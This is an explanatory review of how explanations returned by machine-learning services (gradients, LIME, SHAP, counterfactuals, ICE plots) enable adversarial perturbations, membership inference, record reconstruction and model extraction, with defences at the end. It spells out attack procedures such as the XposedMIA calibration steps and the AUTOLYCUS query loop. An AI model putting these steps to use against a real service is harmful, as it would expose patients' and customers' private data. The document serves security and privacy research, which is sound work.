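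Sui and colleagues tested three attacks on four datasets. Their defence cut the attacks' success rates from 86–96% to 2.5% or less, while accuracy on clean data fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. The strongest competing defence overall left success rates of 5.5% to 12.8%. When they removed the counterfactual part of their method, one attack still succeeded 72% of the time on one dataset. They didn't compare their local explanations with global ones.

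### Matching the explanation to the change

These cases suggest that an explanation should cover the same inputs as the attacker's change. An attacker who changes one program needs an explanation of that program, while one who adds the same trigger to many programs needs a summary of all of them. If the trigger is shared but its position varies, the attacker can use a global explanation to choose the trigger and local explanations to choose the positions. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) similarly divides attacks into individual attacks, which use a separate change for each input, and universal attacks, which use one change for the whole dataset.

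There is a simple mathematical reason for the rule when changes are small. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score at input i. A small change δ alters that input's score by about gᵢ·δ. If the attacker makes the same change to every input, the scores change in total by about

Σ gᵢ·δ = (Σ gᵢ)·δ

so the attacker only needs the signed sum of the gradients to choose the direction that lowers the total most. For a single input, the attacker needs that input's own gradient, which can't be recovered from the sum.

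SHAP values are not gradients, and the formula's approximation fails for large changes. The attacker also wants as many scores as possible to fall below the threshold, and the lowest total score doesn't guarantee that.

A shared change also tends to be larger than a tailored one. Each applicant the lender refuses needs either to clear the missed payments or to supply the references, but a change that works for all of them has to do both.

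An attack can succeed even when the global explanation doesn't match the input exactly, as Mangiacapre and colleagues showed with their global ranking for internet connections. A global explanation can work on single inputs if features have similar effects on all of them, or if the attacker can make changes large enough to compensate for the differences.

### Universal perturbations

Universal adversarial perturbations are a useful test of the rule. A universal perturbation is a single change v that makes a classifier k give a different label to most inputs:

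k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most x

*BackWeak* (2025) credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with first showing that such changes exist. These changes resemble backdoor triggers but work on models that nobody has tampered with. According to *CaptionFool* (2026), they can also transfer to networks with other architectures.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) points out that an individual attack needs the exact input, whereas a universal attack needs only a set of examples and then works on inputs the attacker has never seen. This fits the rule, as does a problem the paper describes in two earlier methods. Those methods oscillate during the search because gradients from different examples point in conflicting directions, so following one example's gradient can undo progress on another.

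Their own method searches for the smallest change that works on all the examples together and respects known relationships between features, such as a borrower's ratio of debt to income. Its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's, and it ran at least 45 times faster. The method also handles the relationships between features differently, so combining the examples can't account for all of these gains.

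A result from network security seems to contradict the rule. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal perturbation attack on a system that looks for malicious network traffic. The attack worked better than the one-step and multi-step versions of the fast gradient sign method, which calculate a separate change for each input.

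However, a universal perturbation can't beat the best possible individual attack under the same limits, because an individual attacker could always choose the universal change. The result shows that the two individual attacks missed changes that would have worked. Both follow the gradient at or near the input, which can be a poor predictor of the effect of larger changes.

Zhang and colleagues also designed their perturbation to dominate the classifier's output. During the search, they favour changes that make the classifier respond much the same way to the perturbation alone as to the perturbation combined with real traffic. The more the perturbation dominates, the less the original input affects the output, and the less an attacker would gain from explaining that input.

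A universal attack may be more practical even if an individual one would work better. Network traffic arrives quickly, and an attacker who has to calculate a new change for every connection may be too slow. A universal perturbation takes time to find, but the attacker can find it in advance and reuse it.

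## What does an explanation returned for one record give away?

Most of the attacks described so far are meant to change a classifier's decision. An attacker can also use explanations to learn about the model or the people whose records it was trained on. Many services return an explanation with each answer, so the attacker often doesn't have to compute one.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's test results, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on people with cancer, confirming that the record was used reveals the patient's diagnosis. An explanation of the model's output for that record might settle the question, but a global ranking of features can't, because it is the same for every record.

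### Why training leaves a trace

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records it uses, so the model's output is often flatter around them. Shokri, Strobel and Zick, in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, a draft from 2019, illustrate this with a network that has a single weight θ and the output

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx))

The network learns from two records, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0. Training raises θ, which makes the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends.

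| Training passes | θ | Slope at x = 1 (in the training data) | Slope at x = 0.5 (not in it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.215 | 0.383 |
| 100 | 4.53 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.007 | 0.206 |

The gradient at a record indicates its distance from the boundary, which is only a rough guide to membership. After 1,000 passes, the slope at the unseen record is 29 times the slope at the training record, so an attacker who receives gradients as explanations could guess that a small gradient means a member. But the unseen record is also closer to the boundary at x = 0. An unseen record at x = 2 would have an even smaller slope than the training record, and the attacker would wrongly call it a member.

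In the final version of the study, from 2021, Shokri and colleagues mainly used the variance of the weights in an explanation. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024), which builds on the same idea, explains that the weights vary more near the boundary because changing a feature there affects the prediction more. It then applies a statistical test to the variance or overall size of the weights.

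In the 2021 study, gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all leaked whether a record was in the training data. According to the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, plain gradients generally leaked the most, and the amount depended on the number of features and classes and on how much the model had overfitted. LIME and SmoothGrad gave no useful signal.

That result covered only some ways of reading an explanation, so it gives only limited reassurance to services that offer LIME. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used explanations, including LIME's, to choose which parts of a picture to disturb, and then measured how the model's confidence fell. Oksuz and colleagues report that this separated members from non-members well on a standard set of small photographs. The same procedure also beat older attacks when it was run without any explanation, so part of its success comes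 from the repeated queries.

### Turning LIME's explanation into a distance

Hamdache and colleagues found a more direct use for LIME in their attack, XposedMIA. The service in their scenario returns a label and an explanation but no probabilities. LIME's explanation consists of a list of weights e and a constant b, and its linear model estimates the probability of the predicted class as e·x + b. If the boundary lies where this estimate is 0.5, the record's distance from it is

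d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

where x is the record on LIME's scale and ‖e‖ is the length of e (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

For example, suppose that two records both have the weights e = (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5.

- One record is (1,1) with b = −0.1. The estimate is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, so d = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.
- The other is (0,1) with b = 0.55. The estimate is 0.4 + 0.55 = 0.95, so d = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

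An attack on the variance of the weights couldn't distinguish these records, because their weights are identical. The constant does differ, and it lets the attacker estimate the probability that the service withheld. The estimate is rough, since LIME's linear model may fit badly, and with 100 classes the real boundary may not be at 0.5.

The attacker also has to know what distance suggests membership. For this they need a calibration set, a few records that they already know to be in or out of the training data. They might have contributed some of the training data themselves, or got hold of a leak. Calibration has three steps:

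1. Request an explanation of each calibration record and calculate its distance.
2. Try every observed distance as a threshold, once with members above it and once with members below it, and keep the direction that gives the most correct answers.
3. In that direction, choose the threshold at which the attack is about equally accurate for members and non-members.

After that, each new record takes one query. The second step matters because members aren't always farther from the boundary by the attacker's measure. With DiVE, which generates altered pictures as counterfactuals, members had smaller distances than non-members.

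Hamdache and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about 30 records for calibration. With only two records from Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping histories, the attacker picked the wrong direction and a threshold of 10.8. By 30 records, the direction was right and the threshold had settled near 5.7. For the counterfactual methods, the tests suggest using 20 to 30 members and as many non-members. The main experiments used 270 to 300 of each on the tabular datasets.

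### How well it works

The same attack works with counterfactual explanations, where the attacker measures the distance between the record and its counterfactual. Hamdache and colleagues tried Growing Spheres, NICE and Wachter's method on tabular data. NICE starts from a nearby real record with a different label, and Wachter's method adjusts the record step by step.

The table gives the share of correct guesses, where 50% is chance. The "gap attack" is included for comparison. It uses no explanation and guesses that a record is a member whenever the model labels it correctly.

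| Dataset | Features | Gap attack | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 446 | 66.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 | 6,170 | 65.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | 14 | – | – | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

LIME clearly leaks membership on Purchase-100. On Texas-100, which contains hospital records, attacks using LIME or NICE do slightly worse than the gap attack, so there is no sign that the explanations helped the attacker infer membership. Unlike the gap attack, though, they don't require the attacker to know the record's true label. On Adult, a census dataset, the counterfactual attacks are no better than guessing, and the LIME distances of members and non-members overlap too much to separate the two groups.

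Much of the benefit to the attacker is needing fewer queries. An earlier attack that used only labels to measure distance to the decision boundary needed about 10,000 queries per record and was right 87% of the time on Purchase-100, 89% on Location and 80% on Texas-100. With Growing Spheres, the attacker needs only one request, because the service carries out the search, and is more accurate on two of the three datasets. The comparison is only approximate because each study trained its own models.

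An error message returned in place of a counterfactual is weak evidence that the record was in the training set. On Texas-100, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, which fits the idea that members lie farther from the decision boundary.

### The link with overfitting

If half the records are members, the gap attack's accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

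so its results imply that the networks for Purchase-100, Location and Texas-100 were 30 to 38 percentage points more accurate on their training records than on new ones. These networks had overfitted badly. The Adult network had no such gap, and the attack failed. Hamdache and colleagues also examined a Purchase-100 network that generalised better, and the distances of its members and non-members were almost indistinguishable. The results show what a careless provider could leak, and a well-trained model may leak much less.

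An attack with 95% accuracy may also be less threatening in practice than it sounds. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and the attack is 95% accurate for both members and non-members. It will correctly identify 95 members and wrongly label 495 other people as members, so only 16% of those it labels as members will be members.

However, an attacker who identifies only the members they are most sure about can do harm even if the attack is inaccurate on average. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly labels at most 1% of non-members as members. In a 2023 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, an attack based on counterfactual distances found 5.1% of members at that level in one test on credit data, about five times as many as guessing would. In several of their other tests, the attack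 performed about as well as guessing.

### Do local explanations leak more than global ones?

Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*. They attacked both kinds of explanation on the same data. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks on two datasets, heart disease and census income, with three versions of each. In the membership tests, half the records were in the training data. Most of their attackers see only explanations and can't query the model.

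A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output for each value of one feature. It is a global explanation, but its horizontal axis can reveal which values occur in the training data. The attacker checks whether all of a person's values appear there. This worked on the heart disease data when the numbers were precise. On the census data it was barely better than guessing, and it failed on both datasets when numbers were grouped into ranges. The attack doesn't use the curve, so publishing the plot without exact values would stop it.

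Goldstein and colleagues introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show one curve per record. Müssener and colleagues class these plots as global because they cover the whole training set, but each curve describes one person. Their membership attack on the plots was very accurate for neural networks and random forests, though it also needed queries to the model.

An attacker can sometimes even read a record off ICE plots. Suppose the lender published them and applicant B, who is (0,1,1), was in the training data. B's curve goes from 2 to 3 in the plot for customer status, stays at 2 in the plot for missed payments, and goes from 0 to 2 in the plot for missing references. B's real score must appear on all three curves, and 2 is the only score that does. An attacker who can match B's curves across the plots can therefore tell that B is a newcomer, because the curve for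 customer status is at 2 only when x1 = 0, and that B's references are missing, by the same reasoning. The attacker can't tell whether B missed payments, because that curve is at 2 either way.

Müssener and colleagues recovered many complete records this way from neural networks, whose outputs were nearly all different, but few from random forests. They recovered none from decision trees, which predicted only 0 or 1.

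The local methods also varied in how much they gave away. Explaining a decision by showing the most similar training records revealed membership with 100% accuracy, because a member is its own nearest neighbour. Attacks on DiCE, a counterfactual method set to return real training records, were more than 60% accurate in every test. The attack on SHAP was highly accurate throughout, but it combined a local explanation with a global one by looking up the record's SHAP values in a published plot of those values for every training record.

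Leakage seems to depend on whether an explanation contains details of individual training records, more than on its scope. The plot of averages leaked least and the nearest neighbours most, but ICE plots leaked heavily despite covering the whole dataset. Müssener and colleagues chose all seven of the methods they considered because they reveal such details, so their results are weak evidence about methods that return only weights. They also had to design different attacks for different methods, which makes the comparison less direct.

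A global explanation can also leak information about the training data, even if it contains no raw data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Naretto and colleagues found that a simple model built to imitate a complex one on all inputs could reveal more about which records were in the training data than the complex model did. The provider can't limit how often people query the simple model once it is published.

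### The record being explained

An explanation can also expose the record it describes, even if that record was never in the training data. Take a linear model and a baseline equal to each feature's average. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − averageᵢ)

and anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve for xᵢ. If each missed payment adds 0.5 to a score, the average applicant has missed one payment, and a report gives missed payments a Shapley value of 1, the applicant has missed 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 payments.

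Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which Toma and Kikuchi proved that, for linear regression, an input can be recovered exactly from its explanation. For other models, Luo and colleagues sent their own records to commercial services to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then estimated other customers' inputs from the explanations those customers received. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. This attack requires another customer's explanation, obtained through a leak or because the customer shared it, so providers should protect stored explanations as carefully as the records themselves.

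Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model doesn't necessarily keep it private. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations of models that didn't take them as inputs. This was possible because other features served as proxies.

### How many explanations make a copy?

Each local explanation describes the model around one input, so an attacker who collects enough of them can build a copy of the whole model. Gradients are especially revealing. Consider a network with one hidden layer of h neurons and the output

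f(x) = Σ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x)

The network's gradient at x is the sum of aⱼ·wⱼ over the neurons that are switched on there. If the attacker moves x until one more neuron switches on, the gradient changes by exactly that neuron's aⱼ·wⱼ. The attacker can repeat this for the other neurons.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, a 2019 analysis of such networks by Milli and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries grows in proportion to h·log h, while the number of label queries must grow at least in proportion to d·h, where d is the number of features. The number of gradient queries therefore doesn't increase with input size. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

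Part of the saving comes from counting queries rather than the numbers they return. The gradient for a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit has 784 values, so ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 labels contain only 1,000. But under a limit on the number of queries, the attacker using gradients needs only a hundredth as many.

LIME and SHAP reveal less per answer. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2024) use these explanations to choose the next query. Their attacker knows the type of model, the classes and the range of each feature, and typically starts with one to five example records per class.

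1. Send a record and receive its label and explanation.
2. Pick the few most important features in the explanation.
3. Create new records by changing those features. LIME reports ranges of values, so the attacker moves a feature just past the edge of its range. SHAP gives no ranges, so the attacker moves it by a fixed step.
4. Send the new records and repeat, keeping the classes in balance, until the query budget runs out.
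5. Train a copy on all the records and labels collected.

The table compares this with earlier attacks that use no explanations. Agreement is the share of test records on which the copy and the original give the same label. The earlier attacks all reached 100%.

| Dataset and model | Queries, earlier attack | Queries, AUTOLYCUS | Agreement, AUTOLYCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, logistic regression | 644 | 100 | 100% |
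| Iris, decision tree | 246 | 10 | 100% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1,485 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Adult, decision tree | 18,323 | 1,000 | 93.7% |

The reduction in queries is largest for the Adult decision tree, but that copy disagrees with the original on about one record in sixteen, and a rougher copy should need fewer queries with or without explanations. Iris, with 150 flowers and four measurements, is also a very easy dataset. The table doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because AUTOLYCUS also chooses its queries differently from the earlier attacks. The evidence that explanations help extraction is therefore much stronger for gradients than for LIME and SHAP.

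Counterfactuals are probably closer to gradients in what they give away, since each one shows the attacker a point just across the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues in which the copied model's predictions matched the target's on about 93% of Adult records after 1,000 queries. They also cite a later attack that recovered decision trees exactly.

### What can the provider do?

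Training a model that generalises well is the measure that affects honest users least, because it makes membership harder to infer without making explanations worse. But it offers no guarantee, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or reconstructing a customer's record from a report.

Differentially private training guarantees a limit on how much anyone can infer about whether a record was in the training data, because it adds noise that keeps any single record from affecting the model much. The guarantee extends to any explanation computed only from the finished model. However, Oksuz and colleagues report that in tests by Liu and colleagues, practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Private training also doesn't protect a new customer's record, because that record isn't in the training data.

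Providers can also make explanations coarser or noisier. In DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods by Oksuz and colleagues, clipping, masking and adding noise cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Extraction was harder to prevent in another study, where slightly distorting the explanations lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker may also be able to average out the noise by requesting the same explanation repeatedly.

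To weaken attacks that use explanations, noise has to change the explanations themselves. MemGuard, a defence that adds noise only to the model's confidence scores, left the attacks by Liu and colleagues almost as effective because the explanations stayed the same. Against XposedMIA with LIME, a provider could try leaving out the constant b, since the attack's formula requires it and most users don't need it. Hamdache and colleagues didn't test this.

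Noise does more harm to counterfactuals. A refused applicant who makes the suggested changes expects to be accepted, but the changes in a noisy suggestion may not be enough. In tests of a private counterfactual generator, the success of model extraction fell towards its level without counterfactuals, while the suggestions kept some of their usefulness. Offering fewer alternatives would also reveal less of the decision boundary, but it would give applicants fewer ways to change the outcome.

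Query limits barely affect ordinary customers, since most people want an explanation of one decision. An auditor who needs thousands of queries would need an exemption. Limits should slow down extraction, although an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. They offer little protection against XposedMIA, which needs one query per target after calibration.

The last option is to withhold explanations, but this deprives honest users of them and isn't always legal. Hamdache and colleagues note that US rules require lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that EU rules require explanations for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. Giving reasons doesn't necessarily mean publishing LIME's weights, though. A lender can tell applicant A "you have missed payments", which is useful and reveals far less than a list of precise numbers.

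Withholding explanations also doesn't stop attackers from running LIME or a counterfactual search themselves. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one extraction attack on images, explanations produced by the attacker kept part of the advantage of official ones. However, a typical LIME explanation takes the attacker 5,000 queries, while an official one takes a single query. Withholding is therefore more effective when combined with query limits, which do little against an attacker who gets an explanation with every answer but can seriously hinder one who needs thousands of queries per record.
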